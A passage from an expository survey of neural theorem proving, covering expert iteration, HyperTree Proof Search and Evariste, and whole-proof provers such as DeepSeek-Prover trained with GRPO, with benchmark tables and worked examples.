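Their substitute was a collection of statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs. The prover proved the easy ones, trained on those proofs, and then tried the rest again. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls this statement curriculum learning. Writing a formal statement takes far less work than writing a formal proof, so people could supply the curriculum much more easily than they could supply proofs to imitate.

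The new system also had a different value function. GPT-f had predicted whether the prover could prove a goal, and its successor predicted how long the proof would be. The training data sorted goals into 11 classes, from 0 for goals that no search had proved, through 1 for proofs of more than 20 tactics, up to 10 for the shortest proofs. If pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i, the goal's score is

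v = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 10·p₁₀) / 10

For instance, a goal with a 50% chance of being in class 10, a 30% chance of class 5 and a 20% chance of class 0 scores 0.65. A goal that can certainly be proved, but only with more than 20 tactics, scores 0.1, whereas the original value function would have scored it near 1. The new version steers the search towards goals it can finish quickly.

This change made little difference. With one search per theorem, the prover solved 56.3% of the validation theorems from Mathlib, compared with 55.6% using the old kind of value function. Both figures are well above the 46.7% it solved before the first round of training on search data, when it had no value function. But that first round hardly helped with the competition problems in miniF2F, where the success rate on the validation half rose from 28.4% to 28.5%. Mathlib consists mostly of general theorems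 and contains few exercises, so the value function's training data included little that resembled a competition problem.

### Retraining compared with more searching

The paper's main experiment compared two loops that started from the same model. Both kept searching for proofs, but only one retrained the model between rounds. Polu and colleagues counted the Mathlib validation theorems each loop had proved so far. Since retraining uses computation that could have gone into more searches, they also estimated how the search-only loop would have done with the same total computation.

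The loop with retraining proved more theorems, and its lead grew. After eight further rounds, a single search with the latest model proved 62.6% of the validation theorems, up from 56.3%. The share of training theorems it could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, while the average length of their proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By then, more than 90% of the training data came from the prover's own searches.

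This is good evidence that learning helped more than plain search would have, but the equal-budget curve was extrapolated rather than measured in a separate run. The retrained loop's total also included proofs from a series of different models, which tend to fail on different theorems, so some of the gain may have come from variety among the models.

The second experiment tested whether the loop could enable the prover to solve problems it couldn't solve at the start. Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generates inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, up to six levels deep. It produced 5,600 statements, 800 at each depth from zero to six. The prover received no proofs of these, only proofs of 100 other inequalities at depth one.

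At depth six, the loop with retraining proved six statements and the loop without it proved none. The prover must have reached those six by first proving easier inequalities, since it had no examples of that difficulty to copy. But six out of 800 is few. Each round also made only one attempt per statement, so the result doesn't show what the original model would have proved with hundreds of attempts.

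For the third experiment, people formalized 327 problems, nearly all from two textbooks for school mathematics contests. The prover attempted each one eight times per round, alongside the inequalities and the Mathlib theorems. By the end, it had solved 100 of the 327, and Polu and colleagues concluded that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

One of those 100 solutions relied on an error in the formal statement of the problem. The original problem defines two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, with a and b different. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, another thread on the Lean chat server, pointed out that the formal version had f in place of g in the second definition. The model's proof sets x to 0, which gives f(0) = b and f(0) = a, contradicting the assumption that a and b differ. OpenAI had chosen this proof to illustrate reasoning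 in several steps, and added a footnote after Bailey's message.

### A small gain on miniF2F

The test half of miniF2F shows how much of this carried over to new competition problems:

| Model | Mathlib test, 1 attempt | miniF2F-validation, 64 attempts | miniF2F-test, 1 attempt | miniF2F-test, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eight rounds | 56.5% | 41.2% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| After eight rounds on Mathlib statements | 63.0% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
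| After eight rounds on all three sets | 62.9% | 47.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

With 64 attempts per problem, the gain from 33.6% to 36.6% is about seven more problems out of 244. The inequalities and textbook problems account for only three or four of them. OpenAI announced a larger difference, 41.2% against 29.3%, but those figures are for eight attempts per problem on the validation half, and the 29.3% is an older model's score. The new system already scored 35.5% on the same measure before its eight rounds.

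The full loop took about 2,000 A100 GPU-days. One search took about six minutes, so the same computation would have allowed roughly 2,000 attempts at each of the 244 test problems. Polu and colleagues did not try this; they made their equal-compute comparison on Mathlib. The starting model gained 5.2 points when its attempts rose from one to eight, and 2.5 when they rose from eight to 64. If the gain kept halving with each eightfold increase, 2,000 attempts would have brought the model to about 35%. On this rough estimate, the loop did only slightly better on this test than using all the computation for search. However, the trained model can be reused, while search would need another 2,000 attempts for each new problem.

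The solved problems included two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One asks for a proof that the sides a, b and c of any triangle satisfy a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc. The model's proof is a single call to `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with a list of hints such as (b − a)² ≥ 0. The tactic does the algebra but fails without suitable hints, which the model supplied. Polu and colleagues thought the system's main weakness was that it couldn't chain more than two or three steps of real mathematical reasoning. The system's results are now far out of date; *OProver* (2026) reports 93.3% on miniF2F with 32 attempts.

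### Later tests of learning against search

In Polu and colleagues' results, training helped less when the model had more attempts at each theorem, and later work confirmed this. On the Mathlib validation theorems, eight rounds of training raised the success rate by 6.3 points with one attempt and 3.8 with 64. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), one round of expert iteration on Mathlib raised the success rate from 30.0% to 40.3% with 16 attempts, but only from 55.55% to 58.55% with about 4,000. Compared with quadrupling the number of attempts, the round of training helped more at 16 attempts and less at about 4,000.

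Training can even make a prover worse when it gets many attempts at each theorem. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a Lean prover with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each proof against the others written for the same theorem. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts, but worse with several hundred. Training had raised the probability of proofs the model already wrote often, but almost never that of the rarest correct proofs.

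Rare proofs matter when a model gets many attempts at each theorem. Suppose training multiplies the chance of a correct proof by 1.2. If the model proves a theorem in half its attempts, its single-attempt success rate rises from 50% to 60%, but it was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 512 attempts. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, the single-attempt rate hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Training that favours common proofs improves the model on the first kind of theorem and neglects the second.

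He and colleagues fixed much of this by giving a slightly smaller reward to correct proofs that the model was already likely to generate. With 128 attempts, their final model proved 88.8% of held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the original model. On miniF2F the improvement was much smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%. The earlier decline therefore came from that training method, and learning from a checker can help a prover prove more theorems even when it has many attempts.

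Expert iteration nonetheless became the usual way to train provers. *MPS-Prover* (2025) ran 26 rounds of it and credits the method to GPT-f, although HOList had used a similar loop a year before GPT-f. *OptProver* (2026) found that the first round helped most and later ones helped less and less, as the remaining problems got harder. But in *BFS-Prover* (2025), the average length of the proofs found tended to increase from round to round, which suggests that the prover was reaching deeper theorems in later rounds.

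The number of statements used in training has grown much faster than the number of rounds. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) used 1.78 million formal statements, while Polu and colleagues used 327 formalized by hand. Other researchers have returned to the problem of the prover having no opponent. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes STP, a system in which a second model, the conjecturer, learns to pose statements that the current prover can barely prove.

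## How does HyperTree Proof Search handle proofs that split into parts?

A tactic can replace one goal with several, and the prover then has to prove all of them. GPT-f kept goals from many unfinished proofs in one queue and expanded them one at a time. HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and colleagues presented in 2022, instead selects a whole candidate proof, works on all its open goals together, and scores it by the estimated chance of proving every one. Their full prover, Evariste, also trains its model while the searches are running.

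### Where the comparison with board games breaks down

HyperTree Proof Search is based on AlphaZero's search, which repeatedly follows one line of play from the current position and then updates its estimates for the moves along that line. Several features of proofs make this method hard to copy.

A Go program can list every legal move, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so a prover has to sample some from a language model. If all of them fail, the failures don't show what to try instead. OpenAI had described the same obstacle a few months earlier. The samples also tend to repeat. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt this kind of prover as open-source software in *NanoProof* and found that duplicates reduced the number of different tactics at 32% of goals.

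One could treat a proof as a two-player game in which one player picks a tactic and the opponent picks which of its subgoals to prove next, roughly as Whalen's Holophrasm did. But AlphaZero can concentrate its search on the opponent's most likely replies, and a prover that did the same might neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove, which would make the rest of the proof useless.

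Tactics also often lead to unprovable goals, like 7 = 5 in the earlier Metamath example. A weak move in chess doesn't necessarily lose the game, so exploring it can still be informative. In theorem proving, "a dead end is just a dead end", according to *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022), Meta AI's public announcement of the system. The difference is one of degree, since chess programs also spend time on lost positions. Lample and colleagues left this contrast with chess out of the conference version of their paper.

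### Goals, tactics and hypertrees

A hypergraph is a graph in which an edge can join one point to a set of points, instead of just to one other point. Here the points are goals, and each edge is a tactic that leads from a goal to the set of subgoals it produces. If the tactic closes the goal, the set is empty. In the earlier Lean proof that n + k ≤ m + k, the tactic `induction k` is one edge leading to two subgoals, and `exact` is an edge from the first of these to the empty set.

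Computer scientists also call this an AND/OR structure. A goal needs only one successful tactic (OR), but that tactic needs proofs of all its subgoals (AND). A finished proof is a hypertree with one tactic for each goal and all the subgoals of each tactic, and every branch ends in an empty set of subgoals. No branch may return to a goal higher up, because that would make the argument circular. If the same goal comes up in two places, the program stores it once, so one proof covers both.

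The search labels a goal solved if at least one tactic closes it or leads only to solved subgoals. It labels a goal invalid if every tactic the model sampled either was rejected by the proof assistant or leads to an invalid goal. All other expanded goals are unsolved.

A goal marked invalid may still be provable, because the model may have failed to sample the right tactic. HyperTree Proof Search stops using tactics that lead to that goal, so it can miss a proof. AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), also bases its search on AlphaZero, but it can sample more tactics for a goal it has already expanded.

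### One round of the search

Each round has three steps: selection, expansion and back-propagation. Selection starts at the theorem to be proved. At each goal g, the program chooses the tactic t with the highest value of

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t))

Q(g, t) is the average value so far of tactic t at goal g, P(t | g) is the policy's probability for that tactic, N(g, t) is the number of times the search has chosen it, N(g) is the sum of these counts over all tactics at g, and c is a constant. The two terms have the same purposes as in rlCoP's formula. Untried tactics start with a Q of 0.5.

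The program then moves to all the subgoals of the chosen tactic, picks a tactic for each, and continues until it reaches goals it hasn't expanded yet. The result is a partial proof, and proving its remaining goals would complete it. The program can follow every subgoal because most tactics produce only one or two, whereas following every reply in chess would quickly produce too many positions.

In the expansion step, the policy samples between 8 and 48 tactics for each unexpanded goal, and the proof assistant runs them. HyperTree Proof Search adds the valid tactics and their subgoals to the hypergraph. When several tactics lead to the same subgoals, it keeps only one (in Lean, the fastest).

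Back-propagation updates the estimates. Each goal at the edge of the partial proof receives a value v, which is 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and otherwise the critic's estimate. Working upwards, the program computes the value of every other goal as

v(g) = v(g₁) · v(g₂) · … · v(gₙ)

where g₁ to gₙ are the subgoals of the chosen tactic. It then adds 1 to the count N(g, t) and v(g) to a running total, W(g, t). The average that guides the next selection is

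Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t)

Suppose a tactic reduces the theorem to two subgoals, A and B. The search has split A into a solved goal, worth 1, and an unsolved goal that the critic values at 0.1, so A is worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If B is worth 0.6, the theorem is worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the tactic's Q is also 0.06. On the next visit, the search tries a different tactic for A. A is now worth 0.5 and B is again worth 0.6, so this visit is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. After two visits, the total W is 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36, and the average Q is 0.36 / 2 = 0.18.

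The better partial proof has a value of 0.30, but the poor first attempt lowers the average. More visits like the second would bring Q closer to 0.30. Averaging slows the search's response to a good discovery, but it also limits the effect of a single estimate that is much too high.

*Nazrin* (2026), a paper on a neural prover for Lean, credits HyperTree Proof Search with pioneering this use of products. GPT-f had already multiplied the estimates for subgoals produced by the same tactic, but its score for a goal did not account for unfinished work elsewhere in the proof. HyperTree Proof Search repeats the multiplication at each level up to the theorem, so the theorem's value on each visit reflects everything that remains to be proved.

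### What the independence assumption costs

Like GPT-f, HyperTree Proof Search treats subgoals as independent, an assumption that Lample and colleagues make "for simplicity" and that can mislead the search. Suppose A = C is true and a tactic replaces it with A = B and B = C. If the model chose a correct B, both subgoals are true, and otherwise both are false. A critic that can't distinguish a correct B from an incorrect one might value each subgoal at 0.5. Multiplying these values gives 0.25, although the chance that both subgoals are true is 0.5. The search would then prefer a worse tactic with a single subgoal valued at 0.4.

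None of the paper's experiments replaces the product with another rule, so they don't show how much harm the independence assumption does. Like AlphaProof, NanoProof has its critic estimate the depth of the remaining proof instead of a probability. This depth depends only on the deepest branch, so the estimate doesn't need the independence assumption, but two equally deep branches count no more than one.

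In Lean, subgoals can depend on each other more directly. A tactic may leave a blank, called a metavariable, to fill in later. If a prover applies transitivity to 3 + 2 = 5 without choosing the middle term, the subgoals are 3 + 2 = ? and ? = 5. If it solved them separately, it could fill the first blank with 3 + 2 and the second with 5. Each subgoal would be trivially true, but the proofs couldn't be combined because they use different middle terms. *Nazrin* calls this interference metavariable coupling. Evariste checks which subgoals share a metavariable, keeps those together, and separates the others where it can.

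### Training while the searches run

Evariste searches for proofs and retrains its model at the same time, whereas expert iteration alternates between the two. Machines called provers search for proofs and send the results to other machines, called trainers, which continually update the model. The provers fetch the new version every five minutes. For Lean, Lample and colleagues used 200 provers and 32 trainers, and each prover needed 48 processor cores just to run Lean.

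The process can't start from an untrained model, because it would never produce a valid tactic. The team first trained a 600-million-parameter model on the text of mathematics papers, then on human proofs containing about a million steps in Metamath and 144,000 in Lean. Adding code or general web text to the papers made the results worse, although Polu and Sutskever had used such a mixture for GPT-f.

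When a search succeeds, Evariste trains the policy on a minimal proof of the theorem, which is the proof with the fewest steps in Metamath and the one that runs fastest in Lean. Failed searches add nothing to the policy's training data, but they help train the critic, which learns from every goal that was solved, invalid or visited often enough. New examples gradually replace old ones, while the human proofs stay in the training data.

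The critic's training targets also differ from GPT-f's, which counted every unproved goal as a failure. Evariste uses 1 for solved goals and 0 for invalid ones, but for an unsolved goal it uses the Q value of the tactic the search currently ranks highest. If that value is 0.18, the critic learns to predict 0.18 instead of 0. These soft targets depend partly on the critic's earlier estimates, but they also include later results from deeper in the search.

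### Results on Metamath

The main Metamath run produced these results:

| Model | Validation, proved at least once in training | Validation, 8 attempts | Validation, 32 attempts | Test, 8 attempts | Test, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before online training | – | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| After online training | 82.6% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

The validation and test scores measure different things. During training, Evariste received the statements of the validation theorems but not their proofs. It tried them many times and trained on any proofs it found. The 82.6% is the share it proved at least once during training, so it measures how many statements the system can prove from a user's fixed list of unproved ones. The score is legitimate because Evariste found every proof itself and the checker accepted each one.

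The test score of 72.4% is the right figure for how well the trained model would do on a new theorem, since Evariste was not trained on the test theorems. The later validation scores partly measure whether the model can reproduce proofs it has learned from. This would explain why going from 8 attempts to 32 adds only 0.2 points on the validation theorems but 6.8 on the test theorems.

Given 32 attempts per theorem, Evariste proved 61.2% of the test theorems even before online training, while GPT-f proved 56.2%. Lample and colleagues attribute this improvement to the new search. But each of their searches could expand up to 10,000 goals, about 40 times as many as GPT-f's, and their model had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search method itself contributed.

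The evidence for online training is stronger. In a smaller experiment, the team compared Evariste with a copy of the model that made as many attempts at the validation theorems but was never updated. The fixed model levelled off at 66%, while Evariste passed 74% after seven days and was still improving.

### Results on competition problems

For Lean, Lample and colleagues trained Evariste on Mathlib statements and on the 327 textbook problems that OpenAI had formalized. In another run, they replaced the textbook problems with the validation half of miniF2F. The results on the test half, with 64 attempts per problem, were:

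| Prover | Competition statements used in training | miniF2F-test | A100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evariste before online training | None | 35.3% | 50 |
| GPT-f | Textbook problems and generated inequalities | 36.6% | 2,000 |
| Evariste, one day | Textbook problems | 38.9% | 230 |
| Evariste, seven days | Textbook problems | 40.6% | 1,620 |
| Evariste | miniF2F-validation | 41.0% | 1,360 |

The best score is 4.4 points above GPT-f's, or about 11 more problems out of 244. Some of that gain came from simple theorems that the team generated with proofs and translated into Lean as extra training data. Without them, the score fell to 38.5%. The saving in computation is more impressive, since Evariste overtook GPT-f after one day with about a ninth of the GPU time, though this doesn't count the thousands of processor cores running Lean.

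Evariste also proved 139 of the 327 textbook problems in seven days, compared with GPT-f's 100, but it made more attempts. After the first day, it had proved 110 and tried each problem about 250 times on average, while GPT-f made eight attempts per round over eight rounds.

On the validation half of miniF2F, Evariste proved 58.6% of the problems at least once while training on their statements. Meta AI later announced 67% on the same problems, without saying whether the system had trained on them. It also announced solutions to 10 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of these is to prove that a + b is at least 19 if a and b are natural numbers such that 7 divides none of a, b and a + b, but 7⁷ divides (a + b)⁷ − a⁷ − b⁷. The model's proof assumes that a + b is less than 19, which leaves finitely many cases, and checks them all. This approach rarely works on olympiad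 problems.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Lample and colleagues tested most of the components on Metamath and on Equations, a simpler environment they built. In Equations, the prover rewrites formulas using 219 elementary rules. It first learned from randomly generated theorems, then attempted 160 textbook-style identities, such as sin(2x) = 2 sin(x) cos(x). In the largest run, Evariste proved 91.3% of the identities, while a model without online training never exceeded 36%, even with a similar number of attempts.

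One experiment varied which tactics the policy learned from. The Metamath figures below are for eight attempts per theorem, and the Equations figures count identities proved at least once during training.

| Training examples for the policy | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred tactics at often-visited goals, as in AlphaZero | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
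| Minimal proofs of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Minimal proofs of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

AlphaZero's way of choosing examples did worst, or tied for worst, in every column. The move that a search ranks highest in a board game is usually worth imitating even before the game ends, but the tactic it ranks highest in a proof may not lead to a complete proof.

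On Equations, the score rose from 40.6% to 78.1% when the policy was trained on the minimal proofs of solved goals instead of all their proofs. A first proof can contain long detours, and training on it would train the policy to repeat them. For example, Evariste's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, but Evariste later found one with 69. Kripner and Straka's prover also removes unnecessary tactics before training, and in one run it could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

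The choice made much less difference on the Metamath test theorems, where all five versions scored between 54.4% and 58.8%, compared with 55.8% before online training. In these smaller runs, online training mostly improved Evariste on the statements it was practising on. The full run, with more than five times as many GPUs, reached 65.6% on the test theorems.

For Lean, the team tried defining a minimal proof as either the fastest or the shallowest. After three days of training, Evariste had proved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems when it learned from the fastest proofs and 47.5% when it learned from the shallowest. The fastest proofs relied less on slow automatic tactics and more on simple rewriting steps.

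Removing the critic and giving every unsolved goal a value of 0.5 lowered the score from 68.6% to 64.8% on Metamath validation, from 57.4% to 52.2% on the test theorems, and from 78.1% to 65.6% on Equations. Replacing the soft targets with GPT-f's all-or-nothing targets had a less consistent effect. Evariste scored 67.6% on Metamath validation and the same 57.4% on the test theorems, but fell to 63.1% on Equations, slightly worse than with no critic. Treating every unfinished goal as hopeless was apparently too pessimistic on Equations.

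Lample and colleagues conclude that online training works better than expert iteration, but the direct evidence comes only from Equations. There, they updated the provers' model every five minutes, every hour, every six hours or never, and more frequent updates led to faster progress and a better final result. On Metamath they compared only five-minute updates with none. Frequent updates may help more in Equations because the model starts out trained only on random theorems that look little like the identities, so it has a lot to learn early on. Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

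### What happened to this kind of search

*ABEL* (Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues, 2024) extended Evariste's approach to a newer version of Lean and reported results close to the best of the time after training on only a few hundred examples. Kripner and Straka reached 50.8% on miniF2F-test with 16 attempts and about 90 times less computation than Evariste. They also had far more problems to practise on, about 97,000 machine-translated statements, so the improvement doesn't come from the search alone.

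Other researchers have questioned whether such an elaborate search is necessary. BFS-Prover, which combines a large pretrained model with a simple best-first search and no critic, scored 72.95% on miniF2F-test. Its developers argue that this simpler method can work better than a search modelled on AlphaZero's. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether that holds when the search can work on subgoals separately and has a trained critic. Seed-Prover, which has a language model write the proof and revise it using Lean's feedback, has since reached 99.6%.

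## What changed when models wrote whole proofs at once?

A prover that writes a whole proof in one pass needs no search program and calls the proof assistant only once per attempt, but it must write every step without being given the goals that remain after the earlier ones. Researchers moved to this kind of prover between 2022 and 2025, first in Isabelle and then in Lean. They soon brought back parts of the older method, such as getting feedback from the proof assistant mid-proof and splitting a theorem into subgoals. Scores on miniF2F-test rose from 41.0% for HyperTree Proof Search to 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. Much of the rise came from millions of machine-generated training examples and from models that reason at length before writing the proof.

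### The first steps, in Isabelle

Language models that worked one tactic at a time had trouble citing the right theorems. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs contains more than 200,000 theorems, too many for a model to memorize or read as input. In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that their model's steps advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time when they cited theorems, compared with 28.2% when they cited none.

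Thor let the model pass such goals to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's tool for calling automated provers. To teach the model when to call it, the researchers ran Sledgehammer on the goals in human proofs and, wherever it succeeded, replaced the human step in the training data with a special marker. Thor proved 57.0% of 3,000 test theorems. The language model and Sledgehammer, run separately, proved 48.8% between them, so combining them within a single proof added about eight percentage points.

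Thor still searched step by step. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had a large language model plan the entire proof and left only the gaps to automation. Their method starts with an informal proof written by a person or a model. A second model translates it into a formal sketch, a series of intermediate claims without justification. Sledgehammer and 11 common tactics then try to prove each claim.

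One of their examples is a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0, multiplies by 28 to get 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and notes that 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states each of these facts in Isabelle, so the automation only has to do the algebra that connects them.

The automation alone proved 20.9% of miniF2F-test. With up to 100 sketches per problem, based on human informal proofs, it proved 39.3%. It proved 34.0% when the model wrote sketches without the informal proofs, so those proofs explain only part of the gain.

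In *Baldur* (2023), Emily First, Markus Rabe and colleagues dropped both the search and Sledgehammer. They trained Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, to write a complete Isabelle proof from the theorem's statement and the text before it in the same file. With 64 attempts per theorem, Baldur proved 47.9% of its test theorems, compared with 39.0% for the stepwise language model in the Thor paper. However, Baldur's best model was much larger, with 62 billion parameters compared with 700 million. Thor, which used Sledgehammer, still outperformed both.

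### DeepSeek-Prover and its 8 million proofs

For OpenAI's 2022 system, people had formalized 327 textbook problems by hand. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a model with 7 billion parameters to translate 869,659 problems into Lean statements. The problems came from online exercises, exams and competitions, and were mostly in algebra and number theory. The model had been trained on statements from Mathlib paired with plain-language descriptions by GPT-4.

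Many of the translations were poor. Some were too easy, so the model graded every statement on a five-point scale and the team discarded those with the two lowest grades. Others had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. The team had the model try to prove "False" from each statement's assumptions alone, and discarded the statement if it succeeded. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

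In one rejected statement, the top row of a 3 × 3 matrix was a, b, c, and the determinant had to equal the same number D for all nonzero a, b and c. The task was to prove that D² = 154. The determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which equals 13 when all three are 1 but 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. D can't equal both, and the model found a contradiction of this kind. The paper then proposes a corrected statement, in which D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c, but this is false because D² is 169 when all three are 1.

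At least 20% of the statements that survived the filters were false. A prover can waste a lot of computation on a false statement, so the team searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stopped when either search succeeded. The team added both kinds of proof to the training data.

*From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), warns about translations that can be proved but change the problem's meaning. These mistranslations do much less harm in training data than in a benchmark, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem can still teach a model how to write valid proofs.

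The team retrained the model on the new proofs and repeated the process, including the translation. With 128 attempts per problem, the score on miniF2F-test rose from 34.0% to 46.3% over four further rounds, although the last round added only 1.2 points. By the end they had about 8 million statements with proofs. The final model reached 50.0% with 65,536 attempts, while GPT-4 scored 23.0% with 64. Even without tree search, DeepSeek-Prover needed only 64 attempts to beat HyperTree Proof Search's 41.0%.

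Xin and colleagues also compared training data. A model that went through expert iteration on Mathlib alone scored 31.2%, and one trained on the translated problems scored 42.6%. The second model had 13 times as much training text, so its higher score could reflect the amount of data, the kind of data, or both. Competition problems also resemble miniF2F much more than Mathlib's general theorems do. Adding more data of the same kind gave smaller gains as the dataset grew. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 added 13.5 points on the test half, and increasing it from 100,000 to 8 million added 2.5.

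### Reinforcement learning from Lean's verdicts

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) kept the 7-billion-parameter size and changed the training. A larger DeepSeek model added comments to the existing proofs, with a plan in ordinary language at the top and an explanation before each tactic. The team also inserted Lean's list of open goals after each tactic. After training on 9.6 million such sequences, the model went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted and 0 for any other.

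The algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. DeepSeek had introduced it earlier that year for mathematics in ordinary language, and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. PPO, the usual algorithm before it, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect, and this second model is typically about as large as the first. GRPO does without it by comparing each attempt with the others on the same problem. If the model writes G proofs of a theorem and proof i earns the reward rᵢ, that proof's advantage is

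Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight proofs pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each proof that passes gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a success counts for more on a theorem that the model rarely proves.

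Training then adjusts the model to increase

J = average of min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

The average runs over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each proof, and then over the proofs. ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model assigns to token t of proof i, divided by the probability the model assigned to it when writing the proof. A positive advantage favours raising this ratio, and a negative one favours lowering it.

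The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, a token in a successful proof stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps a few lucky proofs from changing the model too much at once. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and β, which was 0.02 for version 1.5, sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

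When the attempts at a theorem all fail or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The team therefore selected about 4,500 theorems that the model could prove in some attempts but not others, and had it write 32 proofs of each.

### Cutting a proof at its first error

A whole-proof prover normally starts from scratch after a failure, even if only the last line was wrong. Version 1.5 can keep the part that worked. When Lean reports an error, the program cuts the proof at that point, adds a comment listing the goals still open, and has the model continue from there. The model was trained on proofs with open goals inserted in the same format.

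Each valid tactic also becomes a point in a search tree. The program can resume from any of these points, not just the latest, and chooses among them with a method called RMaxTS. The search has almost nothing to guide it, because Version 1.5 has no critic to judge unfinished proofs. The first complete proof ends the search, so every attempt before it earns a reward of 0.

RMaxTS instead rewards novelty. An attempt earns 1 if it adds at least one new point to the tree and 0 if it only repeats what the search has already seen. At each point, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

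W/N + √(2 ln M / N)

where W is the branch's total reward, N is its number of visits and M is the sum of N over all the branches at that point. The program multiplies earlier rewards and visits by 0.99 each time it visits the branch again, so a reward counts for half as much after about 69 more visits. Without this discount, a branch that produced many new goals early on would keep a high score long after it had run dry.

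The results on miniF2F-test separate the effects of reinforcement learning and search:

| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | After, with RMaxTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | – |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

Reinforcement learning helped regardless of how many attempts the model was allowed, and the benefit did not shrink as that number grew. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that training gave the model new abilities instead of only making its usual proofs more reliable. He, Fried and Welleck later found the opposite with GRPO in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, so the effect evidently depends on how the model is trained, such as which theorems the researchers choose.

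The search made no real difference with 3,200 attempts. With 102,400 attempts, it raised the score by 2.5 points, or six problems out of 244, but each score comes from one run. Most of that gain disappeared when the team removed either the novelty reward or the comment with the open goals. Each of those versions scored 61.1%. The best published score, 63.5%, took twice as many attempts, half with the written plan and half without.

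### Whole proofs compared with stepwise search

In a stepwise search, the language model and the proof assistant alternate. The model runs on GPUs or similar chips and the proof assistant on ordinary processors, so each set of hardware often sits idle while the other runs. A whole-proof prover can generate a large batch of proofs and check them later. First and colleagues estimated that a stepwise search occupied an eight-core TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, for 216 seconds per theorem, while Baldur took about 35 seconds to write 64 proofs. The estimate excludes checking time.

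Researchers could use this saving to run larger models. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang and colleagues noted that the computation needed for search had kept stepwise models below a billion parameters, whereas their method used models with up to 175 billion and called them far less often.

Counts of attempts can exaggerate the advantage of whole-proof generation, though. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 54.9% of miniF2F-test with 3,200 whole proofs per problem. InternLM2-StepProver, a stepwise prover from the same year, proved 54.5% with 204,800 tactics per problem. One proof can contain dozens of tactics, so the difference in computation is much smaller than 64 to 1.

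Whole-proof generation also reduces the computation needed to give the model more context. The model reads the surrounding text once, rather than at every step as a stepwise prover must without special caching. Adding the preceding part of the file raised the success rate of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Baldur model from 40.7% to 47.5%. First and colleagues examined five of the newly proved theorems and found that the model had copied and adapted a nearby proof for three of them. This helps someone extending an existing library, but a new project would have fewer proofs to copy.

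On the other hand, a whole-proof prover has to work out the exact goal at each step, which a stepwise prover is given. This matters less in Isabelle, where a typical proof states its intermediate facts, than in Lean, where a proof is often just a list of tactics. After `induction k`, for example, the text doesn't show the two new goals, and a model that gets one of them wrong will probably write several useless tactics before Lean checks any of them.

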